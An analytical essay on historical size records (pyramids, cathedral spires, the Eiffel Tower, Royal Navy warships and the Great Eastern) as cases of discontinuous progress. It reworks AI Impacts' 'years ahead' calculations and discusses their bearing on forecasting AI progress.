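# Size Records of Structures, Ships and Machines as Cases of Discontinuous Progress

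## What a size record is and how a jump in it is measured

In 1858 British shipbuilders launched the SS Great Eastern, an iron steamship that weighed about 32,000 tons, about five times as much as any earlier ship. The research group AI Impacts calculated in *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) that warships growing at their earlier pace would have taken another 407 years to reach that weight.

A size record is the largest value of a size measure (height, length, tonnage, power) that any object has reached up to a given date. The successive records, with their dates, form a record series. This all-time series can only rise, because a tower that collapses still counts in it. A standing record is the size of the largest object that still exists at a given date, so it can fall. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* (2018), the tallest structures of the 1700s were lower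 than some earlier ones because taller church spires had been damaged and nobody had replaced them.

The standing time of a record is the number of years before someone builds something larger. Shipbuilders passed the Great Eastern in length in 1899 and in gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's enclosed volume, in 1901, so its standing time was about forty years. The figure of 407 years is based only on growth before 1858, and it is much larger than the standing time because ships grew much faster afterwards.

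A record belongs to a single object, so one ambitious project can set a one-off record while ordinary ships or buildings grow much as before. A change in trend is a lasting rise in how fast records, or ordinary objects, grow. The two can look identical on a graph that stops at the jump.

### How AI Impacts found its cases

Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected cases of sudden jumps in many technologies, including explosives, cotton gins, ships and towers. The group was interested in artificial intelligence, where researchers disagreed about whether progress to human-level ability would be smooth or come in a leap. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts explains that it wanted a baseline from other technologies, which evidence about AI in particular could then raise or lower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the collection in support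 of a low base rate for sudden jumps in AI.

The group gathered candidate technologies by asking for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for abrupt graphs and offering a bounty, so its sample was not random. The bounty was between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. The group collected about ninety suggestions and left around fifty unexamined or unfinished. For the ones it took up, it looked for a measure with usable data and avoided measures that would jump for trivial reasons or that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square (an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*).

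AI Impacts ended with 38 trends in about 21 areas, and 20 of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Because the researchers had gone looking for jumps, they treat these counts as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. The bound is loose because they followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

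Nuño Sempere, who had investigated ship sizes independently, used a broader sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, reasoning that its editors had not been thinking about jumps when they compiled it, and judged that 12 had seen a big one. His sample is better than AI Impacts', but his measurements are weaker because he relied mostly on encyclopedia entries and his own judgement. A member of the AI Impacts project replied that its researchers gather data and calculate only after someone has suggested a technology and a cursory look has made it seem promising. The project's finding that 32 percent of its trends had a large and clear jump therefore applies to technologies that passed this screening, not to all technologies.

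### The years-ahead formula

AI Impacts expresses the size of a jump in years. Rick Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, defines a discontinuity as a jump that happened at least ten years earlier than it would have if the preceding trend had held. For a series that grows by a steady amount each year, the calculation is:

years ahead = (new record − old record) / prior rate − years since the old record

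The prior rate is the average yearly growth of the series before the new record. In the project's example, the old record is 600 units and the record has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new object reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of growth at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the new record is 95 years ahead.

Korzekwa applies the same method to a real case. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest suspension-bridge span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. The George Washington Bridge in New York then added more than 500 metres to the record in 1931, which put it about 130 years ahead of that trend.

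The subtraction at the end matters for records that stood for a long time. If a record stands for a century and the next one adds exactly the growth expected over that century, the formula gives zero, so the jump does not count as a discontinuity.

Many series grow by a steady percentage instead of a steady amount. Logarithms turn steady percentage growth into steady addition, so the formula keeps its form:

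years ahead = (log of new record − log of old record) / prior rate of growth in the log − years since the old record

Suppose a record doubles from 100 to 200 units over a century and reaches 800 ten years later. If the trend is steady percentage growth, the rise from 200 to 800 is two more doublings, or 200 years of growth, so the new record is 190 years ahead of the trend. If the trend is linear, the prior rate is 1 unit a year and the new record is 590 years ahead. For a rising record and the same earlier data, the linear figure is always larger, because steady percentage growth already implies bigger steps later on. For a falling record, the linear figure is smaller. In *Discontinuous Progress in technological trends*, Sempere measured the shortest time for a journey round the world and put a 1931 flight 11 years ahead on a linear scale and 40.5 years ahead on a logarithmic one.

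AI Impacts had to choose a curve for every trend. It treated series that did not curve upward as linear, leaned towards exponential when in doubt, and did not generally search for curves that fit better. For size records, leaning towards exponential is cautious because it makes jumps smaller. Other curves can make them smaller still. For example, AI Impacts found no Royal Navy ship more than ten years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which climbs to infinity at a fixed date.

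### The baseline, the thresholds and the "robust" label

The prior rate is the average rate of growth between the first record in the baseline window and the last record before the jump. The baseline window is the stretch of earlier data that the researchers regarded as a single trend. Records in between don't affect the rate, but the choice of window can change it a lot. Suppose a record stood at 100 metres in 1800, 160 in 1850 and 180 in 1900, and someone builds to 240 metres in 1910. A window starting in 1800 gives a rate of 0.8 metres a year and a jump of 65 years, while one starting in 1850 gives 0.4 metres a year and a jump of 140 years.

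The researchers chose windows by judgement, following a few rules. They kept the old trend after one jump and started a new, faster one only after two jumps in a row. They did not score a record with fewer than two predecessors. When a source gave a range, they used the lower figure. When they knew only that progress had happened between two dates, they used the later date.

Denser data allow a stricter test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several candidate curves to four measures of AI ability and compares how well each curve predicts data not used to fit it. A series of tallest structures has at most a couple of dozen records over many millennia, so few can be held back for such a test.

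A jump of at least ten years counts as a discontinuity, and one of at least a hundred years as a large discontinuity. Many jumps that pass these thresholds are still unremarkable. If the earlier records are few, or so scattered that several different lines fit them about equally well, it isn't surprising when the next record misses the best guess. AI Impacts therefore used the term "robust discontinuity" for one that a researcher, judging by eye, considered a clear departure from an established trend.

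Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes these judgements as her own and adds that the more ambiguous the trend, the larger a jump must be to fall clearly outside it. Of the 63 events that produced discontinuities, she judged ten large and robust, and another five robust but under a hundred years. AI Impacts lists five events from the height and ship series among those fifteen. The Pyramid of Djoser and the Great Eastern are in the large group, and the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa are in the group under a hundred years. The underlying data are rough, and Grace had corrected so many errors that she expected more to remain, though she would have been surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

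Even a robust figure describes past progress and does not measure how surprised people were. Korzekwa points out that building heights advanced in different parts of the world, and that probably nobody at the time knew all the records that a historian can now put in one table. Later data can also clarify a trend. When aircraft first crossed the Atlantic, the progress of steamships could have passed for exponential. Later voyages made it look linear, which puts the first flight further ahead of the trend than a forecaster of the day would have placed it. Korzekwa prefers to describe past progress for now, partly because this does not require inventing a hypothetical forecaster.

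### Flat trends and the choice of measure

Because a jump is converted into years by dividing by the prior rate of growth, a modest jump can amount to thousands of years of progress if the record had barely grown before. If the tallest tower measured 100 metres in the year 1000 and 101 metres in 1500, the record grew by 0.002 metres a year, and a tower of 121 metres in 1510 would be 9,990 years ahead of the trend. Had the record climbed from 100 to 150 metres over the same five centuries, the same 20-metre increase in 1510 would be only 190 years ahead. In a real case, Rouen Cathedral raised the record by less than four metres in 1876 but was 307 years ahead of the trend.

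The choice between length and volume matters if growth is linear, but not if growth is exponential and shapes stay the same. If every ship is a scaled copy of the last, volume rises with the cube of length, so the logarithm of volume rises three times as fast as the logarithm of length. The jump and the prior rate both triple, so their ratio stays the same.

Suppose the longest ship grows from 50 to 100 metres over a century, and ten years later someone launches one of 200 metres. On an exponential trend, length would have taken another 100 years to double again, so the ship is 90 years ahead. If the ships have the same proportions, their relative volumes are 1, 8 and 64, and an exponential trend in volume also puts the last ship 90 years ahead. On linear trends, it is 190 years ahead by length but 790 by volume.

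The old English way of rating a ship, builder's old measurement, estimates capacity from length and beam (the ship's width) alone. It subtracts three-fifths of the beam from the length, multiplies the result by the beam and by half the beam, and divides by 94, with all dimensions in feet. The estimate fits steamships less well than sailing ships, because steamships were longer for their beam and gave up much of their interior to boilers and machinery. Displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, avoids this problem because it equals the ship's own weight. The two measures nearly agree for the Great Eastern, giving jumps of 416 and 407 years, but differ more for HMS Warrior, at 77 and 59 years.

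### The jumps in height and ship size

AI Impacts kept separate height series for structures and for buildings, meaning structures that people live or work in. It measured structures to the tip, including antennas, and buildings by architectural height, which includes spires but not antennas. The all-time structure series includes masts supported by guy wires. Another all-time series and the standing series cover only freestanding structures. The earliest trends are exponential and the later ones linear, so switching from height to volume would change many of the later figures.

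No long series exists for the largest ships of all kinds, so AI Impacts used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. The record for all ships is always at least as high as the navy's. Three years before the Great Eastern, the largest ship in the world, the liner RMS Persia, was only slightly bigger than the largest warship, so the record for all ships cannot have been rising much more steeply than the navy's. For the ship figures, AI Impacts assumed linear growth at first and exponential growth in the nineteenth century.

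| Year | Object | Size (ships: tons by builder's old measurement / displacement) | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | 62.5 m | about 9,000 (robust) |
| 2610 BC | Meidum Pyramid | 91.65 m | about 1,000 |
| 1569 | Beauvais Cathedral | 153 m | 138 standing |
| 1874 | St Nikolai, Hamburg | 147.3 m | 224 standing |
| 1876 | Rouen Cathedral | 151 m | 307 standing |
| 1884 | Washington Monument | 169.3 m | 106 all-time |
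| 1889 | Eiffel Tower | 300 m | about 10,000 all-time; 54 standing (robust) |
| 1908 | Singer Building | 186.57 m | 383 buildings |
| 1909 | Metropolitan Life Tower | 213.36 m | 320 buildings |
| 1931 | Empire State Building | 381 m | 19 all-time and standing; 10 buildings |
| 1963 | KVLY-TV mast | 628.8 m | 20 all-time, with guyed masts |
| 2004 | Taipei 101 | 509.2 m | 13 buildings |
| 2009 | Burj Khalifa | 829.8 m to tip; 828 m architectural | 32 all-time freestanding; 35 standing; 90 buildings (robust) |
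| 1701 | HMS Royal Sovereign | 1,883 | 11 |
| 1756 | HMS Royal George | 2,047 | 13 |
| 1762 | HMS Britannia | 2,116 | 10 |
| 1795 | HMS Ville de Paris | 2,351 | 31 |
| 1804 | HMS Hibernia | 2,530 / 4,200 | 25 / 17 |
| 1839 | HMS Queen | 3,104 / 5,100 | 41 / 35 |
| 1852 | HMS Duke of Wellington | 3,759 / 5,829 | 41 / 25 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | 22,990 / 32,160 | 416 / 407 (robust) |
| 1859–60 | HMS Victoria | 4,116 / 7,000 | 12 / 30 |
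| 1860 | HMS Warrior | 6,039 / 9,180 | 77 / 59 (robust) |
| 1863 | HMS Minotaur | 6,643 / 10,690 | 13 / 23 |
| 1876 | HMS Inflexible | 8,946 | 33 |

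## The Egyptian pyramids: a jump from concentrated state labour

The Pyramid of Djoser at Saqqara, south of Cairo, is the earliest jump in the height series and one of the largest. It reached 62.5 metres in about 2650 BC, while the tallest older structure in AI Impacts' data reached 13 metres. Some eighty years later, King Khufu's Great Pyramid at Giza reached 146.6 metres. Both pyramids date from Egypt's Old Kingdom, which lasted until about 2150 BC. Its later kings built far smaller pyramids, and no structure in the series was taller than Khufu's until the spire of Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

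### Five records in about eighty years

Egypt's earlier rulers and officials had mastabas, flat-topped rectangular tombs made largely of mudbrick. Djoser's builders stacked six mastaba-like tiers into a stepped pyramid. Bárta (2005), in *Location of the Old Kingdom Pyramids in Egypt*, describes it as the first monumental complex made entirely of stone. Djoser's successor Sekhemkhet began but never finished another step pyramid, and a third, probably King Khaba's, was also smaller than Djoser's. The size record next rose under Sneferu, the first king of the Fourth Dynasty, who built three giant pyramids.

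Sneferu's pyramid at Meidum began with steps, which the builders later filled in to give it smooth sides. Part of it collapsed in antiquity, and the ruin is now about 65 metres high, so its record height of 91.65 metres is a reconstruction.

In the sixteenth year of his reign, Sneferu moved his burial ground north to Dahshur, where his architects planned a smooth-sided pyramid from the start. When it was about 46 metres high, cracks appeared in the masonry, and the architects reduced the slope from 54° to 43°. The change of angle gives the Bent Pyramid its name. With a base of 188 metres and a constant slope of 54°, it would have been about 129 metres high, but it was finished at about 105 metres.

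The builders of the Red Pyramid, also at Dahshur, used the gentler slope throughout and widened the base to 220 metres, so it reached almost the same height. Bárta links the trouble at Dahshur to the local bedrock, tafla, which was too weak for such a load.

Khufu, Sneferu's son, moved to the solid limestone of the Giza plateau. His pyramid is only about ten metres wider at the base than the Red Pyramid, but its sides rise at about 52°. At the Red Pyramid's 43°, it would have reached 107 metres. The steeper slope, which the firm rock probably made safe, added nearly all of the last 40 metres of the record.

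| Pyramid | Date BC (approx.) | Base (m) | Height (m) | Volume (m³) | Sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djoser | 2650 | 121 × 109 | 62.5 | 330,400 | six steps |
| Meidum | 2610 | 144 | 91.65 | 638,733 | steps, later filled in |
| Bent | 2605 | 188 | 105 | 1,237,040 | 54°, then 43° |
| Red | 2590 | 220 | 105 | 1,649,000 | 43° |
| Great (Khufu) | 2570 | 230 | 146.6 | 2,583,283 | about 52° |

### Reworking the Djoser figure

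AI Impacts starts its series at 5 metres in 10,000 BC and has 13 metres in 4000 BC. For an exponential trend, this gives:

prior rate = ln(13 / 5) / 6,000 = 0.000159 a year

At this rate the record doubles about every 4,350 years. The step from 13 to 62.5 metres is ln(62.5 / 13) = 1.570, or 9,860 years of growth. The last record was set 1,350 years earlier, so the pyramid is 8,510 years ahead of the trend, which AI Impacts rounds to "about 9,000". On a linear trend, with the record growing by 1.3 millimetres a year, the pyramid is 35,775 years ahead.

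The Meidum Pyramid was 1,074 years ahead of the previous trend if that trend includes Djoser's jump, which more than doubles the prior rate of growth. Measured against the rate before Djoser, it was about 2,360 years ahead. Grace did not count Meidum as a robust discontinuity because it is unclear how the trend should continue after one such jump. She regards Djoser's pyramid as the start of a faster rate of growth, which was about one metre a year from Djoser to Khufu.

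The Bent Pyramid is only 12 years ahead of its trend, and AI Impacts ignores the jump because the pyramid's date is too uncertain. The group's source dates it to 2605 BC, but another common date, about 2600 BC, would alone reduce the jump to seven years. Djoser's date matters much less, since the date of about 2680 BC that some scholars give his complex changes a figure of 8,510 years by only 30.

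The baseline is the weak part of the calculation. The researchers wrote "old, sparse" beside the Djoser case but still counted it as robust. They argued that the large early jumps probably do not depend on exactly which earlier records they had. Adding some candidate earlier records tests this.

Including the Tower of Jericho, a stone tower of about 8.5 metres from around 8000 BC, doesn't change the size of the jump if the series still starts in 10,000 BC, because the tower is then only an intermediate record. If the series starts at Jericho instead, the earlier growth looks slower and the jump rises to about 13,400 years.

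The 13-metre record matches a temple terrace in the Mesopotamian city of Uruk, often called the Anu Ziggurat. According to Artefacts Berlin's *About the project*, its builders raised the terrace at least ten times, to about 12 metres, and radiocarbon dating places the White Temple on top between 3517 and 3358 BC. The terrace therefore probably reached its full height some five centuries later than AI Impacts assumed. Correcting the date increases Djoser's lead, because it means the earlier record was growing more slowly. Some descriptions say the temple stood 21 metres above the plain, and including it reduces the lead to about 4,200 years.

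The Grand Menhir Brisé, a standing stone raised in Brittany around 4700 BC, has a bigger effect. It now lies broken, and its pieces add up to about 20 metres. Whether a single stone is a structure in the same sense as a tower is debatable. If it is, and if all 20 metres count even though part of the stone was below ground, Djoser's pyramid is about 2,300 years ahead.

| Earlier records assumed | Years ahead, exponential | Years ahead, linear |
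|---|---|---|
| 5 m in 10,000 BC; 13 m in 4000 BC (AI Impacts) | 8,510 | 35,775 |
| 8.5 m in 8000 BC (Jericho); 13 m in 4000 BC | 13,430 | 42,650 |
| 5 m in 10,000 BC; Uruk 13 m in 3450 BC | 9,960 | 39,730 |
| 5 m in 10,000 BC; Uruk 12 m in 3450 BC | 11,550 | 46,450 |
| 5 m in 10,000 BC; Uruk with temple 21 m in 3450 BC | 4,180 | 16,190 |
| 5 m in 10,000 BC; Grand Menhir Brisé 20 m in 4700 BC | 2,310 | 12,970 |
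| 5 m in 10,000 BC; imaginary 30 m in 3000 BC | 2,520 | 8,750 |
| 5 m in 10,000 BC; imaginary 54 m in 3000 BC | 80 | 860 |

Djoser's jump would fall below a hundred years on the exponential trend only if someone found a structure from around 3000 BC that was almost as tall as the pyramid. AI Impacts is right that the existence of the jump does not depend on a complete list, but its size in years does. Any figure from about 2,000 to 14,000 years is defensible, even before considering a linear trend.

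### Stone, food and boats

The height series leaves out some of the preparation for Djoser's pyramid. A few hundred metres to the west lies the Gisr el-Mudir, a walled stone enclosure of about 360 by 620 metres. Archaeologists tentatively date it to shortly before Djoser and still disagree about its purpose. Landreau, Piton and colleagues (2024), in *On the possible use of hydraulic force*, cite an estimate of more than 100,000 cubic metres for the volume of its walls. Djoser's pyramid was nearly five times as tall as the previous record, set many centuries earlier in another country, but had about three times the volume of these walls.

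Local geology made the stone easier to quarry. The limestone at Saqqara lies in beds 30 to 60 centimetres thick, separated by softer clay and marl, so workers could free a block as thick as the bed by making vertical cuts. A typical large block in Djoser's pyramid weighed around 300 kilograms. In the pyramid of Khafra, a later king who built at Giza, structural blocks weighed more than 2.5 tons, and some lintels in Khufu's pyramid weighed 50 to 100 tons.

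Landreau and colleagues estimate that the seven largest pyramids contain about 25 million tons of stone, which builders moved in less than 150 years. If they worked ten hours a day, 300 days a year, they had to cut, move and place about 50 tons an hour on average. The pace for the Great Pyramid alone must have been higher. If Khufu's workers built it in twenty years on the same schedule, they placed about 43 cubic metres of stone an hour, or roughly 100 tons.

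Nobody knows exactly how the builders lifted the stones. The architect Jean-Philippe Lauer calculated that a ramp for the Great Pyramid would have needed at least 1.56 million cubic metres of material, more than half the pyramid's volume. The archaeologist Mark Lehner prefers a delivery ramp from the quarry and smaller ramps wrapped around the pyramid, which would have needed much less. Others favour levers and stairways. Landreau and colleagues propose that Djoser's builders floated stones up a central shaft with water. Their evidence is that the terrain and the shafts would suit such a system, which is far from proof that anyone used one.

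There is better evidence for how the work was organised than for how the stones were lifted. Bárta describes an economy in which the capital, Memphis, taxed the whole country and redistributed the surplus, part of it to the pyramid workers as bread, beer, fish, cloth and sandals. Fifteen of the 22 Old Kingdom pyramids he lists stand within about seven kilometres of the city, close to its workers, workshops and stores. At Meidum, farther south, Sneferu could probably draw on existing towns, since large cemeteries surround the site.

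Giza had few inhabitants before the Fourth Dynasty, so the state had to build a support town there. Lehner's excavations uncovered bakeries, breweries, places for drying fish, silos, a royal administrative building and sleeping quarters for at least 1,600 to 2,000 workers, who were only part of the labour force. The Greek historian Herodotus, writing two thousand years later, reported 100,000 workers, while most modern estimates are in the low tens of thousands.

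In 2013 a team led by the French archaeologist Pierre Tallet found papyri from Khufu's reign at Wadi al-Jarf, an ancient harbour on the Red Sea. They include the logbook of an official called Merer, whose crew carried limestone by boat from the quarries at Tura, on the east bank of the Nile, to Giza, probably for the outer casing of Khufu's pyramid. Other papyri from the harbour are accounts of the food that the state delivered to such crews.

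Historians describe this system in different tones. Marc van de Mieroop, quoted in World History Encyclopedia's *Old Kingdom of Egypt*, writes that the kings compelled thousands of labourers to work on their monuments. Bárta estimates in Archaeology's *In the Reign of the Sun Kings* (2020) that perhaps a quarter of the population profited from the Great Pyramid. Both can be true, since a state can feed the people it conscripts.

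The kings also took resources away from other buildings. At Meidum, tombs for members of the royal family covered up to 6,048 square metres, but at Dahshur, Sneferu's family received standard tombs of about 600 square metres, and Khufu continued the policy at Giza. Potters began to make miniature plates and bowls that held symbolic amounts of food and drink for the cult of the dead. Bárta interprets these changes as savings by an overstretched state.

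Sneferu's three pyramids together contain about 3.5 million cubic metres, over a third more than Khufu's Great Pyramid. Egypt therefore already had the capacity to build on that scale a generation earlier, and Khufu set the record by putting the effort into one steep pyramid on good rock.

### Why later pyramids were smaller

Pyramids shrank unevenly after Khufu's Great Pyramid. His immediate successor, Radjedef, built one of 131,000 cubic metres, but Khafra then built one of 2.2 million, just three metres lower than Khufu's. Bárta next lists a king called Baka, who left unfinished a pyramid with a base of about 210 metres. Menkaura's pyramid, the last at Giza, is 65 metres high and has about one-eleventh of the Great Pyramid's volume. By the Sixth Dynasty, most kings had a standard model with a base of about 78 metres and one twenty-fourth of the Great Pyramid's volume.

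One explanation for the decline in pyramid size is cost. According to *Archaeology*, royal building had nearly bankrupted Egypt by the end of the Fourth Dynasty, and droughts then reduced harvests and taxes. The smaller family tombs also suggest strain, but they appeared under Sneferu, before the two largest pyramids. The droughts came in the Fifth Dynasty, after Menkaura had already built a smaller pyramid, so they cannot have started the decline, though they may help explain why kings did not return to colossal pyramids.

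Bárta stresses that the rock near Memphis could not carry a colossal pyramid, so kings who wanted to build close to the capital had to build smaller. He also suggests that ramps and rubble may have made the Giza site hard to use for years after each project. These are plausible reasons for leaving Giza, but they do not explain why Menkaura's pyramid is smaller than Khufu's, since both stand on the Giza plateau.

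The evidence for a change in royal priorities is more direct, because archaeologists can measure what the kings built instead. Sneferu's complex had 64 running metres of wall decoration and Khufu's had 100. The complex of Sahura, the second king of the Fifth Dynasty, had 370. Storerooms took up less than 200 square metres of Khafra's pyramid temple and 916 of Sahura's. Six Fifth Dynasty kings also built separate temples to the sun god Ra.

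The storerooms gave the king some control over his officials. Under the Fourth Dynasty, most top officials were close relatives of the king, often his sons, as The Met's *Egypt in the Old Kingdom (ca. 2649–2130 B.C.)* describes. In the Fifth Dynasty, people from outside the royal family took many of the highest offices, and the king came to depend on them. Priests placed goods on the altars as offerings, and officials then received the same goods as pay. Some of these officials built lavish tombs of their own. The god Osiris, whose realm of the dead was open to all Egyptians, also gained importance, and the kings did not control his worship as they did Ra's.

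Cost and priorities are hard to separate, because carved walls and storerooms need far less stone than a colossal pyramid. A king who could no longer afford a Great Pyramid would have had good reason to prefer reliefs. An explanation that combines the two is probably right for the Fifth and Sixth Dynasties, when decoration, storerooms and powerful officials all appear together. Menkaura's reign is harder to explain this way because, although he added storerooms beneath his pyramid, most of the other changes came after him.

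### Monuments as displays of power

In a 1990 paper, the archaeologist Bruce Trigger proposed a broader theory that tries to explain both why the giant pyramids were built and why they stopped being built. Bradley (2001) summarises it in *The Birth of Architecture*. Trigger argued that people normally avoid unnecessary effort, so a building that takes far more labour than its function requires is a form of conspicuous consumption. He considered control over energy, including other people's labour, the most basic measure of political power, and a huge monument makes that control visible for a long time. He expected such monuments to appear while a political system is forming and people are still competing for authority.

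The pyramids fit this in outline. Kings built the largest within about 150 years of the first, and later kings, with a larger and more settled administration, built small standard ones. The timing at the start fits less well, because Egypt had been a unified state for several centuries before Djoser, and the kings of its first two dynasties built nothing comparable. First Dynasty kings were buried with hundreds of sacrificed people, another extravagant display of power, which their successors gradually gave up. A supporter of Trigger could count this as an earlier round of the same behaviour, but the theory then does not predict when rulers will display their power by building high.

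John Cherry argued in 1978 that societies build monuments when they are becoming more complex and again when their political order is under threat. William Rathje had already interpreted the changing size of the pyramids in a similar way. The second half of Cherry's argument fits Egypt poorly, because Fifth Dynasty kings built smaller pyramids even as they were losing power to their officials. Their sun temples might count as the expected response, but then a threat to the king would no longer predict a larger monument.

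Other archaeologists dispute the link between monuments and rulers. Gillespie (2013) questions Trigger's assumption that large monuments always go with social hierarchy. Stanish argues that ritual centres with large monuments could coordinate many groups without strong central control, and cites Göbekli Tepe, a site in Turkey about 11,000 years old, as an early example. The height series begins with structures like its stone pillars, which are five to six metres tall. The objection is weak for Giza, where tax, barracks and logbooks are independent evidence of a strong state. But it affects the baseline, because part of the trend before Djoser may come from communities that organised work very differently.

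A Darwinian version of the theory treats monuments as waste that natural selection can favour, for example because it advertises an elite's strength. Carleton, McCauley and colleagues (2019), in *Agent-based model experiments cast doubt on Dunnell’s adaptive waste explanation*, tested Robert Dunnell's form of this idea in a computer simulation. Their agents wasted effort about half the time at first, but selection soon cut this to between 5 and 7 percent. The result counts against Dunnell's mechanism but not against Trigger's argument, since a king can gain from a display that does nothing for his subjects' survival.

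Bradley objects that all these general theories make too little use of the evidence from particular monuments. In Egypt, for example, the measurable differences in rock, slope, labour and competing projects explain more about the pyramids' heights than a king's wish to show his power does. That wish is a reasonable explanation for wanting a colossal tomb, but Khafra and Menkaura presumably both had it, and Khafra built to 143.5 metres and Menkaura to 65.

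### The long gap after Khufu

The volume of a pyramid grows with the cube of its height, so a pyramid of the same shape as Khufu's but 10 percent taller would have needed 33 percent more stone. The extra 855,000 cubic metres would have been enough for two and a half pyramids like Djoser's. Any later king who wanted the record had to outdo the largest concentration of labour in Egypt's history by a wide margin, while the wealth of the state was going to more temples and officials.

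Some later structures came fairly close to the Great Pyramid's height, and one or two may have exceeded it. Estimates for the lighthouse of Alexandria, from the third century BC, run from 115 to 135 metres, and the Jetavanaramaya, a Buddhist monument in Sri Lanka, reached about 122. Estimates for the Yongning Pagoda in Luoyang, which stood from 516 to 534, range from 137 to 240 metres. Ancient travellers gave the Kanishka Stupa near Peshawar a height of up to 171 metres, though modern estimates are nearer 120. If the higher figures for the pagoda are right, the Great Pyramid lost its record almost eight centuries before Lincoln Cathedral.

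## Spires, the Washington Monument and the Eiffel Tower: from stone to iron

In 1311 the builders of Lincoln Cathedral in England finished a spire about 160 metres high and took the height record from the Great Pyramid. The all-time record stood until 1884, when the Washington Monument reached 169.3 metres. Five years later, Gustave Eiffel's firm used wrought iron instead of stone to build the Eiffel Tower to 300 metres. This added 131 metres to the record in one step, compared with 23 metres in the 4,450 years up to 1884.

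### What limits a tall structure

A column has to carry its own weight, so the stress at its foot grows with its height. If the column is equally wide all the way up, and stress means the weight resting on each unit of area, then:

stress at the base = density × height

Masonry weighs roughly 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre, so each metre of height adds 0.24 kilograms per square centimetre to the pressure at the base. Eiffel, Koechlin and colleagues (1885), in *Tour en fer de 300 mètres de hauteur*, told the French Society of Civil Engineers that even the boldest stone buildings bore no more than 15 to 20 kilograms per square centimetre. The exceptions were a few piers in Paris, such as those under the dome of the Panthéon, which bore 29.4. The mortar set the limit, however strong the stone was. If the pressure is limited to 20 kilograms per square centimetre, a straight masonry column can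 be at most 83 metres high.

Builders can go higher by tapering. A solid pyramid has a third of the volume of a straight column with the same base and height, so the average stress under it is a third as large, or about 12 kilograms per square centimetre for the Great Pyramid. The most economical taper, if weight is the only load, keeps the stress the same at every level. Weidman and Pinelis (2004), in *Model equations for the Eiffel Tower profile*, derive the shape, which widens exponentially towards the ground:

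area at the base = area at the top × e^(density × height / stress)

The table applies both formulas to typical materials. For iron and steel, it uses only half the permitted stress because the other half is reserved for wind loads.

| Material | Stress allowed for weight (kg/cm²) | Density (kg/m³) | Highest straight column | Base area ÷ top area, 300 m tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masonry, bold buildings | 20 | 2,400 | 83 m | 37 |
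| Masonry, Panthéon piers | 29.4 | 2,400 | 122 m | 12 |
| Wrought iron, Eiffel's limit | 500 | 7,700 | 650 m | 1.6 |
| Modern structural steel | about 750 | 7,850 | 955 m | 1.4 |

Iron is about three times as dense as masonry but can safely carry about 25 times the stress. Stone does not fail outright at any particular height, but the amount needed grows so fast with height that a very tall tower becomes unaffordable.

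Wind pushes a tower over with a force that acts far above the ground. For a tower of constant width, the overturning moment (the force multiplied by the height at which it acts) is:

overturning moment = wind pressure × width × height² / 2

Doubling the height quadruples the wind's overturning moment. The tower's weight resists this with a moment equal to the weight times half the width of the base. A stone tower has more than enough weight to resist the wind. According to Eiffel and his colleagues, wind raised the greatest stress in the Washington Monument only from 20 to 25 kilograms per square centimetre. In their own design, wind stressed the iron as much as weight did.

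The ground is usually the weakest material. In Eiffel's 1885 design, the soil carried at most 4.6 kilograms per square centimetre, less than a hundredth of what the iron carried. Engineers must spread the load over a wide footing, and do so evenly, because a tower leans if one side sinks.

### Church spires and a falling record

Spires added height with little material because they were hollow and narrowed to a point. Many had timber frames covered with lead, and storms and lightning could easily destroy them. Lincoln's spire blew down around 1549. The tower at Beauvais in northern France collapsed in 1573, four years after its completion, and a fire in 1647 destroyed the spire of St Mary's in Stralsund, on the Baltic coast. Strasbourg Cathedral, finished two centuries earlier, then became the tallest structure in the world.

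| Year | Tallest standing structure | Height (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1311 | Lincoln Cathedral | 160 |
| 1549 | St Mary's, Stralsund, after Lincoln's spire fell | 151 |
| 1569 | Beauvais Cathedral | 153 |
| 1573 | St Mary's, Stralsund, after Beauvais fell | 151 |
| 1647 | Strasbourg Cathedral, after Stralsund burned | 142 |
| 1874 | St Nikolai, Hamburg | 147.3 |
| 1876 | Rouen Cathedral | 151 |
| 1880 | Cologne Cathedral | 157.4 |
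| 1884 | Washington Monument | 169.3 |
| 1889 | Eiffel Tower | 300 |

Beauvais, St Nikolai and Rouen all fell short of Lincoln's lost spire, so none of them appears in the all-time series. In the standing series, AI Impacts scores each as a jump of more than a century. It calculates the prior rate from 5 metres in 10,000 BC to the last record before the jump, which gives between 1.2 and 1.3 centimetres a year:

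- Beauvais: (153 − 151) / 0.01264 − 20 = 138 years
- St Nikolai: (147.3 − 142) / 0.01176 − 227 = 224 years
- Rouen: (151 − 147.3) / 0.01198 − 2 = 307 years

At that pace, the record would have grown by less than three metres in the 227 years after 1647. St Nikolai added just over five, and the extra metres count as 224 years of progress. Rouen added less height than St Nikolai but scores higher because only two years had passed since the previous record.

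The loss of the spires lowered both the record that the next builder had to beat and the prior rate by which the formula divides. A baseline starting at Lincoln in 1311 would make that rate negative, because the standing record fell by 18 metres between then and 1647, and the formula would give no sensible answer. Grace did not count any of the three as robust. They show builders regaining lost height, although Rouen's new spire was cast iron and so belongs partly to the next technology.

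### The Washington Monument

The Washington Monument is a hollow stone obelisk, begun in 1848 to a planned height of 183 metres. Work stopped in 1854 at 46 metres and did not resume until 1880. Eiffel and his colleagues blamed the foundations. They said the shaft had tilted, so engineers had to rebuild the footing from below and reduce the planned height to 169 metres. Eiffel was arguing for an iron tower and had reason to stress the tilt, but the army engineers who took over did have to enlarge the foundations before building higher. The usual American account is that the private society in charge ran out of money, and *5.4. A New City Hall* (The Architecture Professor, 2020) describes the stump as a sign of weak national will. National pride at the centennial of 1876 finally led Congress to act.

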